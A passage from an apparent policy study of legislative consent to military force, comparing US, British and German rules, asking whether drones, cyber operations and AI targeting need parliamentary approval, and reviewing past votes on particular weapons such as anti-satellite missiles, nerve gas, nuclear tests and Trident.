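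Anderson argued on 8 June, before the Senate acted, that a concurrent resolution could matter in such a case even without the force of law. When the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. A resolution adopted by both chambers is good evidence of that will. It also weakens the executive's claim that Congress has accepted presidential wars by staying silent.

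Government lawyers can reply that the Senate refused three times after June to repeat its order, so Congress and the president are no longer at an impasse. The opponents' best answer is that the Constitution requires Congress to approve a war, and the Senate did not approve one by rejecting withdrawal 49–50. A court would first have to agree to hear the case.

### How the British convention grew

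British governments face no deadline for seeking parliamentary approval of military action. Tony Blair asked the Commons to approve the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, two days before it began, and won by 412 votes to 149. His successors found it difficult to deny Parliament a similar vote. In March 2011, David Cameron's government acknowledged a convention that the Commons should debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency, and it soon relied on that exception. British aircraft and a submarine attacked targets in Libya on 19 March, and the Commons approved the action two days later by 557 votes to 13. Cameron lost a vote on military action in Syria in 2013, then sought approval again before joining the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq in 2014 and in Syria in 2015.

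The convention's wording provides for a debate, but most people had come to expect a vote. In 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, told Parliament that the government would not write the convention into law. He also said it did not cover British personnel serving with allied forces. In 2015 the public had learned that British pilots on exchange with allies had taken part in air strikes in Syria before the Commons approved any there.

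### Strikes first, statements afterwards

On 14 April 2018 Britain joined the United States and France in attacking Syrian chemical weapons sites, a week after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. The Commons was on its Easter break and due back two days later. Theresa May led a minority government and could not count on winning a vote. She told members afterwards that the strikes had to be quick to prevent more suffering and protect the security of the operation, and that ministers had relied on intelligence they could not share with Parliament.

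Rishi Sunak's government gave similar reasons in January 2024, when British jets joined American attacks on the Houthis in Yemen, who were firing on merchant ships. Sunak said the strikes were limited and in self-defence, and made a statement to the Commons on the next sitting day. The two countries carried out four more rounds of strikes by the end of May. The Commons debated the Red Sea in late January but never voted on the campaign.

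The practice continued after the change of government in July 2024. In April 2025 British aircraft bombed buildings near Sanaa where the Houthis were making drones, and the defence secretary, John Healey, told the Commons the next day. Prime Minister Keir Starmer kept British forces out of the opening attack in the Iran war, but on 1 March 2026 he agreed to let American aircraft use British bases against Iranian missile sites, for what he called a limited defensive purpose. The Commons did not vote beforehand. The convention refers to committing British troops, so, like most consent rules, it barely covers lending a base.

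Ministers have a reasonable case for secrecy. Aircrew flying against air defences are safer if the enemy does not know when they are coming, and a debate can reveal the limits of an attack as well as its timing. A strike is also over before parliament could change anything, which is similar to the German Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning about the evacuation from Libya.

The critics reply that neither urgency nor secrecy fits these cases well. The Commons could have met in the week after the Douma attack, as it did in August 2013, and Trump had already tweeted that missiles "will be coming". The United States, Britain and other governments publicly warned the Houthis on 3 January 2024, before the first Yemen strikes, and the Commons was sitting again from 8 January. Members could have debated whether to use force without hearing targets or dates. They had done that in December 2015,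 and British jets took off for Syria within hours of the vote. However, Islamic State had no serious air defences, so that example does not settle whether a prior debate would put aircrew at greater risk.

The reasons for acting without consent also weaken as attacks are repeated. An emergency can explain Britain's first attack on the Houthis, but the fifth came more than four months later. A German government in that position would have needed the Bundestag's approval to continue, whereas the British emergency exception does not require a vote afterwards.

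### Proposals to write it down

In March 2011 the foreign secretary, William Hague, promised to put the duty to consult Parliament into law, but the government abandoned the plan. Clare Short, who had resigned as a minister over Iraq, had proposed a similar bill in 2005, which failed. After the 2018 strikes Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the Labour Party, called for a war powers act. Starmer promised one when he ran for the party's leadership in 2020. In 2024, as opposition leader, he supported the strikes on Yemen and suggested that a sustained campaign or troops on the ground would need a vote. His government had not introduced a bill when the Iran war began.

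Ministers mainly object that a statute requiring Parliament's consent would bring in the courts. Judges might have to decide during an operation whether it was an emergency, and soldiers might not know whether their orders were lawful. A bill could forbid courts to review the government's decision, but members of Parliament would then have to enforce the requirement themselves, as they do now.

In 2019 a Commons committee recommended a resolution of the House instead, defining when the government must ask for approval and what it must tell members. This would make evasion more embarrassing and avoid litigation, but it would still depend on the governing party's members being willing to punish their own ministers. British members have a stronger sanction than Congress because they can dismiss the government by a simple majority, but few would bring down their own party over a one-night air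 strike.

### What makes a consent rule hold

Consent rules hold up better under pressure if a court will enforce them. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that the government should have asked the Bundestag before the flights over Turkey. The ruling came five years after that mission, but ministers have had to plan later missions knowing that judges may check their reasons. American presidents have not had to worry about courts in the same way, and the British Supreme Court held in 2017 that judges do not enforce political conventions. But no German government has tried to fight a long war against the Bundestag's wishes, so the court's authority has not faced a test as severe as Iran.

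Cutting off funds has been more effective than lawsuits at ending American wars. In July 1973 a federal judge ordered an end to the bombing of Cambodia. An appeals court suspended the order, Justice William O. Douglas reinstated it, and the other justices overruled him the same day. The bombing stopped on 15 August because Congress had made Nixon accept a law that cut off the funds. After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, Congress set a date after which Clinton could no longer pay for most of the mission in Somalia.

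Legislators are reluctant to refuse money for troops already in combat. In 1999, Congress funded the Kosovo war even though the House had declined to authorize it. Under the War Powers Resolution, such funding does not count as consent unless Congress says so explicitly, but Clinton's lawyers argued that the Kosovo funding did. The Iran war is expensive enough for Congress's control over funding to matter. It had cost more than $38 billion by 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and in June the administration needed Congress to fund it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Yet the resolutions that the two chambers fought over ordered a withdrawal without cutting off funding. Anderson suggested that the chambers could agree on rules guaranteeing a simple-majority vote on a funding cutoff attached to a spending bill. A president who vetoed that bill would lose the rest of the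 money in it. Funding cutoffs work poorly against short strikes. The British government, for example, can pay for a few missiles from existing budgets and the Treasury's reserve.

An expiry date forces a government to seek approval again only if there are consequences for not doing so. German soldiers lose their legal mandate when the Bundestag declines to renew it. When Trump passed the 60-day deadline, a few Republicans switched sides, but the war went on. Consent with no end date can long outlast the situation that produced it. In January 2026, British aircraft bombed an Islamic State arms store near Palmyra, in Syria, though the Commons had last voted on strikes there in December 2015.

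Rules requiring parliamentary consent depend on a trigger that the government cannot define for itself. Ireland's threshold for troop numbers meets that condition. Germany's test of expected armed action is vaguer, but it works because a court makes the final decision on whether it is met. British ministers decide what counts as an emergency, and American presidents decide when hostilities begin and end. Obama's lawyers argued in 2011 that months of air operations over Libya were not hostilities, and Trump claimed in 2026 that a ceasefire had ended hostilities while the blockade continued.

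## Whether forces without soldiers need consent

Many requirements for parliamentary consent depend on the use of soldiers. In Ireland the requirement depends on how many are sent, in Germany it depends on whether they will take part in armed action, and the British convention refers to committing troops. A government that attacks with machines or software can argue that it has met none of these conditions. American officials made a similar argument in 2011, when they told Congress that air strikes in Libya posed too little danger to Americans to count as hostilities. German judges had taken a very different approach in a 2008 case about unarmed surveillance aircraft.

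### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

American forces began attacking Muammar Gaddafi's military on 19 March 2011. On 4 April the United States handed command to NATO, and from then on it mostly refuelled allied aircraft and supplied intelligence. But it kept striking air defences, and from 23 April it also fired missiles from Predator drones. The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution ran out on 20 May, and Congress had not authorized the operation.

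On 15 June the Obama administration told Congress that the limit did not apply. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before a Senate committee two weeks later. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, first noted that Congress had never defined hostilities. Senator Jacob Javits, one of the law's main sponsors, had accepted that the term was vague. Koh concluded that its meaning had to come from practice, and relied on a 1975 letter in which government lawyers described hostilities as a situation where American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units.

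Koh also argued that Congress in 1973 mainly wanted to protect American troops and to avoid another war like Vietnam that it could not end. He found support in the text, which starts the clock when a president introduces American forces "into hostilities". If the law is meant to protect those forces, a campaign that barely endangers them is far from its purpose.

He then described four limits on the Libyan operation. The United States had a supporting role in a NATO mission to protect civilians. Its forces had suffered no casualties and were not trading fire with the enemy. Without ground troops, the operation was unlikely to grow into a larger war. And the strikes were a tiny fraction of those in Kosovo in 1999, when American forces used more than 23,000 weapons. Koh accepted that he might have decided differently if any of these limits had been missing, so he did not claim that low risk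 to Americans was enough by itself.

Koh cited Lebanon in 1983 to show that earlier presidents had gone further. The Reagan administration denied that marines there were in hostilities, even though attackers had killed four of them. Such precedents are weak evidence of what the law means, because they are cases of presidents avoiding the deadline.

Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar who testified the same day, disputed Koh's account of what Congress had wanted. In *Libya and War Powers*, Fisher (2011) pointed out that Nixon's bombing of Cambodia had helped build support for the law. Everyone understood that campaign as hostilities, although it involved no American ground troops or heavy American losses. Fisher added that, by the administration's reasoning of 15 June, a stronger country could "pulverize another country" without entering hostilities if its own casualties were low. Koh's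 testimony partly answers this objection by treating the scale of the strikes as a separate limit, but he gave no figure at which bombing becomes hostilities.

Koh (2011) made the administration's position harder to defend when he confirmed in *Questions for the Record* that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya for the purposes of international law. A House committee had explained in 1973 that it chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it considered hostilities the somewhat broader term. If so, forces in an armed conflict must also be in hostilities. Koh replied that the committee had not made clear what either term meant. The law professor Robert Chesney thought Koh was struggling on this point (Chesney, *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, 2011). Fisher noted that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which had defended the president's power to start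 the operation, did not agree that hostilities were absent. A more sympathetic commentator thought Koh's case could have persuaded Congress if the administration had made it earlier (Opinio Juris, *Too Bad Administration's WPR "Hostilities" Gambit Isn't Working (It Might Have)*, 2011). Instead, officials had first offered a couple of sentences, which critics had two weeks to ridicule.

Congress never settled the question. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation and 238 to 180 against cutting off most of its funding. NATO ended its campaign in October.

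Trump's lawyers took the argument further in 2025. In September American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that officials said were carrying drugs, and the administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels. As the 60-day limit approached, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities, according to the Washington Post. Officials explained that drones made most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. The strikes had killed more than 60 people by then. This argument rested mainly on the attackers' safety, whereas Koh had relied on four limits together.

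### Unarmed crews over Turkey

The German case arose from the invasion of Iraq. Turkey feared Iraqi retaliation and asked its NATO allies for help. From 26 February to 17 April 2003, AWACS aircraft made 105 surveillance flights in Turkish airspace. German soldiers were on every flight and made up about a third of the crews. The aircraft are unarmed, but their radar reaches at least 400 kilometres and they can direct fighters against an intruder. Gerhard Schröder told the Bundestag that the flights were routine and strictly defensive, and therefore needed no vote. The Liberals (FDP) moved to force a vote, lost by 303 to 274, and sued. In Germany a parliamentary group can defend the Bundestag's rights in court even when the majority does not want to, whereas American judges have dismissed similar suits by members of Congress.

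The government argued that it needed consent only once soldiers actually used force. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this because parliament could then only ratify the decision or order a retreat. The court's test is whether there is a concrete expectation of fighting, which requires two things. First, a mission's purpose, powers and circumstances must provide tangible evidence that it may lead to armed force. Second, the fighting must be close, either in time or because the response to an attack would follow so automatically that no political decision could come in between. The flights over Turkey met this test by the time NATO allowed its forces to attack aircraft with clearly hostile intent, as the war began. It did not matter that no Iraqi aircraft ever entered Turkish airspace.

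Much of the reasoning applies to forces without soldiers at the front. The judges assessed an integrated military system as a whole, not part by part. Unarmed soldiers take part in an armed operation if they supply information that is important for the use of weapons or give orders to use weapons. A defensive purpose makes no difference, and in doubtful cases the court must interpret the rule in parliament's favour. Armed force endangers German soldiers, but the judges also justified the vote by the risk that a limited action could grow into a larger war, which remains even when an aircraft has no crew.

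*Parliamentary Consent to the Use of German Armed Forces Abroad*, a commentary on the ruling (2019), describes the German trigger as likely "imminent involvement in hostilities". The American law uses almost the same words, but in Germany judges make the final decision on what they mean. In practice, the Bundestag also votes on small, low-risk missions, which Wagner lists as one reason it votes so often.

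The court had not always favoured parliament. According to the Bundestag's *Parlamentsheer unter exekutivem Befehl* (2008), it had stressed the government's priority in foreign policy in 1984 and 1987, in cases about American missiles and chemical weapons in West Germany. Neither case involved deploying German soldiers, so a government might still argue that stationing weapons without troops is a matter for the executive.

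### Five situations

The table applies both tests to operations that put few or no soldiers in danger. In the American column, consent means approval by Congress if the operation lasts more than 60 days. Courts have not ruled on these exact situations, so the entries are interpretations.

| Situation | United States, under Koh's four limits | Germany, under the 2008 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone flown from home soil | Not required for limited strikes; arguable for a long campaign | Clearly required |
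| Autonomous weapon sent abroad without a crew | Not required for limited strikes; arguable for a long campaign | Arguable, with the stronger case for consent |
| Cyber operation | Not required in most cases; arguable if it kills or destroys | Arguable if it destroys; clearly required if it directly supports an armed attack; not required for spying alone |
| AI target proposals for an ally's strikes | Not required for limited help; arguable on a large scale | Clearly required if German soldiers supply the targets; arguable if the ally runs the software |
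| Autonomous air defence in an allied country | Not required for occasional interceptions; arguable in a long exchange of fire | Clearly required if soldiers operate it and an attack is likely; arguable without soldiers; not required in calm conditions |

A drone pilot in Germany takes part in an armed operation much as a pilot above the target does. The German defence ministry's report on armed drones (BMVg 2020) stated that their use requires the Bundestag's prior consent, under the same constitutional rules as other weapon systems. A lawyer could still object that the Parliamentary Participation Act covers deployments outside Germany and that the pilot never leaves. An American president could order the same pilot to make a few strikes without Congress's approval, because the pilot faces no enemy fire. Senator Richard Durbin, whom Fisher quotes, rejected this reasoning in the case of Libya,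 saying that "hostilities by remote control are still hostilities" because drones were doing the killing that fighter aircraft would otherwise have done.

The British government has already carried out a drone strike without a parliamentary vote. On 21 August 2015, a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, more than three months before the Commons approved strikes on the group there. David Cameron told MPs about the killing more than two weeks after it happened, and a parliamentary committee examined the policy on such strikes the following year.

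In Germany, it is harder to say whether an armed machine that selects its own targets needs consent. The Act defines a deployment by whether soldiers take part in armed action, so a government could argue that nobody takes part once the machine has left. But the constitutional rule refers to armed forces, and the judges held that an ordinary law cannot bindingly define that concept. The officers who launch the machine and set its limits also give orders for the use of weapons. The point about automatic responses applies even more strongly here, since there may be no decision left for the Bundestag to influence after the launch.

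The American law covers the introduction of "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities, and it is unclear whether an uncrewed vessel belongs to those forces or is only their equipment. With nobody aboard, Koh's limit on exposure would favour the president, but his limit on escalation might not, for example if the vessel operated close to China. According to Wagner, French practice exempts naval missions because the high seas do not count as abroad. An autonomous vessel that fired from international waters would presumably be exempt too.

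A cyber operation can damage a power grid without anyone crossing a border. Michael Bothe, the lawyer who had represented the Liberals in the AWACS case, argued in a statement to the Bundestag that under international law a cyberattack counts as force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of armed force. German judges may borrow this standard but do not have to, because they held in 2008 that the constitutional meaning of a deployment does not depend directly on international law. The need for consent is clearer when hackers switch off a radar so that bombers can pass, because the hackers are an essential part of the attack. Spying alone probably needs no consent. The Bundestag did not vote on a 2015 operation in which, according to a 2016 report in Der Spiegel, a Bundeswehr unit broke into an Afghan mobile phone network to help find the kidnappers of a German aid worker.

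Most cyber operations would pass Koh's test easily, because they expose no troops and cause little violence. The law professor Ashley Deeks argued in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020) that such operations are hard to see and do not need strong legislative support, so legislatures can only react afterwards. Nigel White, a professor of international law, makes a similar argument about Britain in *Strengthening democratic control of UK war powers* (2024), explaining that remote warfare and hybrid warfare, which mixes military and non-military methods, often build up gradually. There may then be no obvious moment to ask for a vote.

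The AWACS ruling is most relevant when German soldiers supply targets for an ally's strikes. If they run an AI system during a campaign and pass its proposals to the ally's pilots, they provide information that is important for the use of weapons. If the government only delivers the software and the ally's staff run it, no German soldier takes part, and the delivery looks more like an arms export. The rule might then not cover the software, even if it finds far more targets than a German analyst, whose work the rule would cover.

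Koh treated intelligence and refuelling as evidence of a limited role. The War Powers Resolution does cover assigning American service members to command, coordinate or accompany foreign forces that are fighting. But Koh argued that this clause creates only a duty to report, since otherwise assigning a single adviser could start the 60-day clock, and Chesney thought he was arguably right. The clause would not cover software anyway, because software is not a service member. However, Koh also counted violence that American forces had "facilitated", so a system that produced thousands of targets for an ally might exceed his limit on means.

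In Germany, whether air defence in an allied country needs parliamentary approval depends on whether the government expects it to fight. In December 2012, during the Syrian civil war, the Bundestag approved sending Patriot missile batteries to Turkey with up to 400 soldiers. In 2023 Germany stationed Patriots in Poland without a mandate, because the government did not expect them to fight. An autonomous battery with a German crew would fall under the same rule. In the AWACS case the response to an attack would have been almost automatic. With an autonomous battery it would be fully automatic, so switching it on may be the last decision anyone makes before it fires. The United States sent a missile defence battery and about 100 soldiers to Israel in October 2024 without a vote in Congress, and the crew later fired at incoming missiles. Since Congress did not insist on a vote when soldiers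 were present, it is unlikely to do so for a battery without them.

### Does lower risk weaken restraint?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens would hesitate to start a war if they had to fight and pay for it themselves. Critics of remote warfare worry that it removes this restraint. White cites the scholar Tara McCormack, who argued in 2016 that states see remote methods as intervention with less "skin in the game" and therefore use them without parliamentary approval or scrutiny.

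In experiments by the political scientists James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, Americans were more willing to support using force with drones than with ground troops. Polls by the Pew Research Center found a similar gap. In February 2015, 47 percent of Americans favoured sending ground forces against Islamic State and 49 percent were opposed, while in May 58 percent approved of drone strikes on extremists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. These questions concerned different enemies and countries, so the gap cannot be attributed to the weapon alone.

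Legislators also treat the safety of American troops as a reason not to act. John Kerry, who chaired the Senate committee, defended the Libyan operation in June 2011 by saying that "No American is being shot at", as Koh told its members. Congress cut off funding for the Somalia mission after the deaths in Mogadishu, but it let the Libyan campaign continue without authorizing it or cutting off its funding. Two cases are weak evidence that American casualties prompt Congress to act, and later votes fit that theory poorly. Congress has not ended the Iran war despite American deaths, yet in 2019 it voted to end support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, which put few Americans in danger. Many members were angry about Yemeni civilian deaths and the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

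Crewless forces can also prevent escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump prepared retaliatory strikes but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a crew had died. Once a parliament has agreed to a mission, it therefore has reason to prefer a drone to a crewed aircraft, even if drones make governments more willing to propose missions.

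Supporters of consent who accept the concern about restraint can amend the triggers rather than oppose machines that keep soldiers safe. White argues that ministers should answer to Parliament for remote warfare except in cases of necessity, while accepting that its secrecy and uncertainty seem to favour leaving it to the government. An amended trigger would put members on record, but it could not make voters care more about a war that affects them little, and members might approve crewless missions more readily.

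### Triggers that turn on effects

A trigger can depend on what an operation does to other people instead of who takes part in it. The National Security Powers Act, which senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed in 2021, defined hostilities as any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, even if they used it remotely or intermittently. This definition removes Koh's limit on exposure, because it counts force by Americans as well as force against them. It would have covered the drone strikes in Libya and the attacks on boats in the Caribbean, but it might not cover a cyberattack that wiped a bank's records. Congress never passed the bill, which would also have shortened the 60-day limit to 20 days.

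The Yemen resolution of 2019 stated that hostilities included refuelling foreign aircraft in flight for missions in the Yemeni war. Legislators could list AI target proposals as hostilities in the same way. The wording would be precise, but they would have to update the list whenever the armed forces found a new way to help.

White's proposed resolution for the British Parliament would require the prime minister to get prior approval for any significant use of force, which would normally mean one that makes Britain a party to an armed conflict. The government would have to report smaller operations before they began or as soon as possible afterwards, and members could vote to stop them. White's examples of smaller operations include training rebel troops and a one-off drone strike, but not a policy of such strikes. Requiring approval for armed conflicts would have covered both American cases,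 since the Obama and Trump administrations each acknowledged an armed conflict while denying hostilities. But governments might be less willing to acknowledge an armed conflict if doing so required a vote.

A German amendment could keep the present rule and also require consent whenever the Bundeswehr, or a system acting on its orders, is likely to kill, injure or cause destruction abroad, or to select targets for others to attack. This would extend the consent requirement to machines operating without soldiers and to software that a German unit runs for an ally. It would not cover software that Germany had sold, unless the wording also included support after delivery.

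American law already has triggers based on an operation's effects, but they only require that Congress be notified. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress within 48 hours about certain lethal operations outside major war zones, whether it uses a drone or a raiding party. A similar duty covers sensitive cyber operations. Officials decide whether a cyber operation qualifies partly by estimating the chance of political retaliation and of unintended damage.

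These estimates show a weakness of effects-based wording. Anyone can count soldiers before they leave, but a government has to predict effects, and it can avoid a vote by predicting small ones. Cyber operations are the hardest case because a public vote could warn the target, and a single operation may be over before legislators understand it. Notifying a committee suits these operations better than a vote of the full chamber. For longer campaigns, legislators could require a vote once an operation has killed people or caused serious damage, whatever the government predicted.

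## Votes on particular weapons before AI

Legislators can also act before any operation by deciding which weapons the armed forces may have, and they did so long before the German dispute over armed drones. The best-documented cases come from the US Congress, which writes the defence budget in great detail and can attach a condition to almost any line. Some of these controls outlasted the governments that opposed them, while others only delayed a weapon. Their effect depended largely on whether outsiders could count the weapon and watch its tests, whether it had its own budget line, and what rival countries did in the meantime.

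### Anti-satellite missiles: a ban that depended on Moscow

In the early 1980s the US Air Force was developing a small missile that an F-15 fighter would launch in a steep climb. Its last stage would home in on a satellite and destroy it by collision. The Soviet Union already had a working weapon, which manoeuvred close to its target and exploded. Many members of Congress feared an arms race in these weapons and wanted to negotiate limits first.

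Congress restricted tests of the anti-satellite missile. The Federation of American Scientists had argued that a halt to tests in space would hold back the homing sensors, which were the most important and least developed part of the technology. For 1985, Congress banned tests against objects in space until 1 March and allowed up to three after that (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The president first had to certify that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union, and Ronald Reagan did so on 20 August (White House, 1985). Congress also required 15 days' notice, which delayed the test by nine days. On 13 September the missile hit an ageing research satellite about 345 miles above the Pacific. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* (2009) reports that Navy physicists were still using the satellite's data and were surprised to lose it.

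That December Congress adopted a much stricter condition. Section 8097 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-190* (1985) barred the use of money from that act "or any other Act" to test the weapon against an object in space. The ban would end only if the president certified that the Soviet Union had carried out such a test after 3 October 1985. In August Reagan had certified his own good faith, but the new certification depended on a Soviet action. Members of Congress would have known if he certified a test that had not taken place, because American radars tracked Soviet launches.

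The Soviet Union had not tested its anti-satellite weapon since 1983, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a 'Star Wars' Threat of Own* reported Moscow's warning that it would resume testing if the United States tested against a target in space. The Air Force kept to the letter of the law by aiming its next two missiles at stars. The Reagan administration objected in *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987) that Moscow could easily wait because it had a proven weapon, and that the pause was "tying our hands". It also argued that a treaty would be hard to write, because some systems not designed as weapons could still destroy satellites.

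The administration planned three more tests in space for 1988, but the Pentagon cancelled the missile that year. By 1986 the estimated cost had risen from $500 million to more than $5 billion, and the homing guidance had technical problems. One Republican congressman blamed both these problems and the opposition in Congress for the cancellation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*. The two causes are hard to separate, because the delays to testing added to the cost. After the cancellation, when there were no more tests to prevent, the House rejected a permanent ban by 205 votes to 197.

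The law had named one weapon system, and a different system later provided the same capability. In February 2008 the US Navy shot down a failing American spy satellite with a ship-launched missile designed for missile defence, after engineers had modified its software. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) warned that debris from a destroyed satellite endangers other spacecraft. Many countries can track this debris. In April 2022 the White House decided on its own to give up destructive tests of this kind, as Hennigan (2022) reported in *White House Bans U.S. Anti-Satellite Weapons Tests*. Members of Congress still favour spending bans, and current American bills on AI and nuclear launch use them.

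### Nerve gas: money in return for certificates

Binary chemical weapons keep two chemicals apart until the weapon is fired, when they mix to form a nerve agent. The United States had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, and Reagan asked for money to start again with binary shells and a bomb called Bigeye. In June 1983 the House voted 216 to 202 to reject a compromise that would have kept most of the money (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 186* (1983)). In the Senate, Vice President George H. W. Bush cast the deciding vote for the weapons in July (the Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas*) and again in November after a 46–46 tie (NZPA-Reuter's *Cash for nerve gas*).

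The compromise of 1985 released the money in stages. Before the Pentagon could buy or assemble binary weapons, the president had to certify that NATO had formally adopted a goal calling for them, that the United States had a plan with NATO's supreme commander for deploying them, and that it had consulted its allies. Final assembly could not begin before October 1987, or until 60 days after a further certification that it was necessary for national security and met safety standards. The Pentagon had to plan to store the two chemicals in separate states. For Bigeye, it had to report how the bomb had performed in operational tests and which shortfalls it was prepared to accept.

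Reagan (1986) certified the NATO conditions on 29 July 1986. He noted that NATO's council had adopted the goal while sitting as its Defence Planning Committee, in which France took no part. The House still voted 210 to 209 on 13 August to withhold the money until October 1987 (Voteview). Negotiators for the two chambers then agreed to let the Pentagon start buying shells but not assemble them that year. In exchange, the House got wording it wanted on an unratified nuclear arms treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees OK $291.8-Billion Defense Bill*. Reagan sent the certificate for final assembly of the shells on 16 October 1987 (White House, 1987), and production began in December.

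The last certificate was the only one an administration could not supply. In 1989 Congress provided another $47 million for shells on the condition that the Army first certify that its supplier, the Marquardt Company, was delivering canisters fast enough to clear a backlog by October 1990. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, sent monthly reports on the deliveries. By the end of June 1990 the Army accepted that Marquardt would miss the deadline (GAO, *Chemical Weapons*, 1990). The condition hardly mattered by then, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on 1 June to stop making chemical weapons.

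The certificates delayed production but did not prevent it. The Army later had to destroy more than 258,000 of these shells. Reagan could certify that the weapons were necessary whenever he wanted them, but the Army could not certify a delivery rate that auditors were checking every month.

### Nuclear tests: a halt with a timetable

By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia and France had paused their nuclear tests. On 3 August Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican, and four Democrats proposed amending an energy spending bill to end American tests (Congressional Record, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, 1992). The amendment would halt tests for nine months, then allow up to 15 to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and ban all tests after 30 September 1996 (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Testing Ban*).

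The Senate voted 68 to 26 for a nine-month halt to nuclear tests, although President Bush had threatened a veto. Seventeen Republicans voted for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. The House agreed in September by 224 to 151. Bush then dropped his opposition, partly because the same bill paid for a huge science project in Texas, a state he needed to win in the coming election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*.

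Bill Clinton, who won that election, extended the pause and never used the 15 tests. In 1996 two senators tried and failed to keep testing possible after the deadline. The administration argued that this could derail negotiations on a worldwide ban. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, in a statement printed in the Congressional Record, credited the halt with helping to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

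The final text, in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, lifts the ban if a foreign state tests after the 1996 deadline. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, but the United States set off no nuclear explosions for more than 25 years afterward. Its laboratories had learned to check old warheads with simulations and experiments. Seismic stations around the world would also have detected a test, giving other countries an excuse to test too. The law stopped the tests while the laboratories developed ways to check warheads without them, and after 1998 presidents had their own reasons not to resume.

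### Small warheads: a ban on research

In 1993 Congress banned research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. The Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads* calls the ban the Spratt-Furse amendment, after its two Democratic sponsors. They worried that presidents would be more willing to use a small warhead. A ban on research prevents the armed forces from finishing a design and then pressing Congress to buy it.

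A ban on research into small nuclear warheads is much harder to check than a ban on tests. Physicists work on small and large warheads in the same laboratories, and much of the knowledge applies to both. The wording could cover too little or too much, depending on what a lawyer thought might "lead to" a weapon. In March 2003 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the ban, saying it hindered efforts against chemical and biological weapons, as Kucia reported in *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research*. Energy Department officials added that it kept scientists from advancing their work. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who led the defence of the ban with Edward Kennedy, argued that no nation had developed small nuclear warheads since it took effect, according to the American Institute of Physics. Outsiders had no good way to confirm her claim, because other countries also do their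 design work in secret.

George W. Bush signed the repeal on 24 November 2003. The same law authorized up to $6 million for studies of advanced weapon concepts, within a nuclear weapons budget of up to $6.4 billion (Arms Control Today's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research*). In a budget that large, a forbidden project could easily go unnoticed among permitted ones.

Congress kept the narrower power of specifically authorizing any engineering work on a low-yield weapon. In 2018 it gave up that power and required only that the energy secretary specifically request the money. It also approved a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, which the Trump administration wanted in response to Russia's small nuclear weapons. Engineers made it by modifying a warhead already in service, and it was at sea within about two years.

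### Trident: two votes on submarines

Britain's nuclear weapons are Trident missiles carried on four submarines. In December 2006 Tony Blair's Labour government proposed to replace the submarines. No law required a vote in the House of Commons, but on 14 March 2007 the government asked members to support the steps needed to maintain the deterrent beyond the life of the existing system. Members first rejected, by 413 votes to 167, an amendment stating that the case was not yet proven (TheyWorkForYou's *Trident Replacement* (2007)). They then passed the government's motion by 409 to 161. Many Labour members voted against the government, which needed Conservative support to win.

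The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, complained that ministers had refused to delay the vote or answer a committee's concerns. Members were approving a programme before they had a design or a firm price. They voted again on 18 July 2016, when the government sought support for building four new submarines at an estimated cost of £31 billion. The motion passed by 472 votes to 117 (UK Parliament's *MPs debate the UK's nuclear deterrent* (2016)). Labour let its members vote as they wished, and about 140 voted for the motion and 47 against. Of the 59 Scottish members, 58 voted against, although the submarines are based in Scotland (International Business Times UK's *British MPs vote overwhelmingly to renew Trident weapons system*).

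By 2016 the government had spent years and large sums on the design, which made refusal expensive. The CND's *What is 'Trident Replacement' and what role does Parliament play?* points out that the 2016 vote is not binding and that the Commons could still reverse it. Even so, the two votes gave the project support that has survived several changes of prime minister and one of governing party. Both votes were about submarines, which are few, enormous and impossible to build in secret. Ministers did not ask for a similar vote when they announced a new warhead in 2020 or raised the ceiling on warhead numbers in 2021.

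### Belgium: bans in ordinary law

Belgium passed the world's first comprehensive national ban on antipersonnel mines in 1995. Its factories had stopped producing them in 1990, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*. A bill that the defence committee took up in 1996 then closed a gap in the law by barring the state itself from keeping mines in its depots, as the title of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 3 janvier 1933* (1996) shows. A law of March 2000 made the ban permanent.

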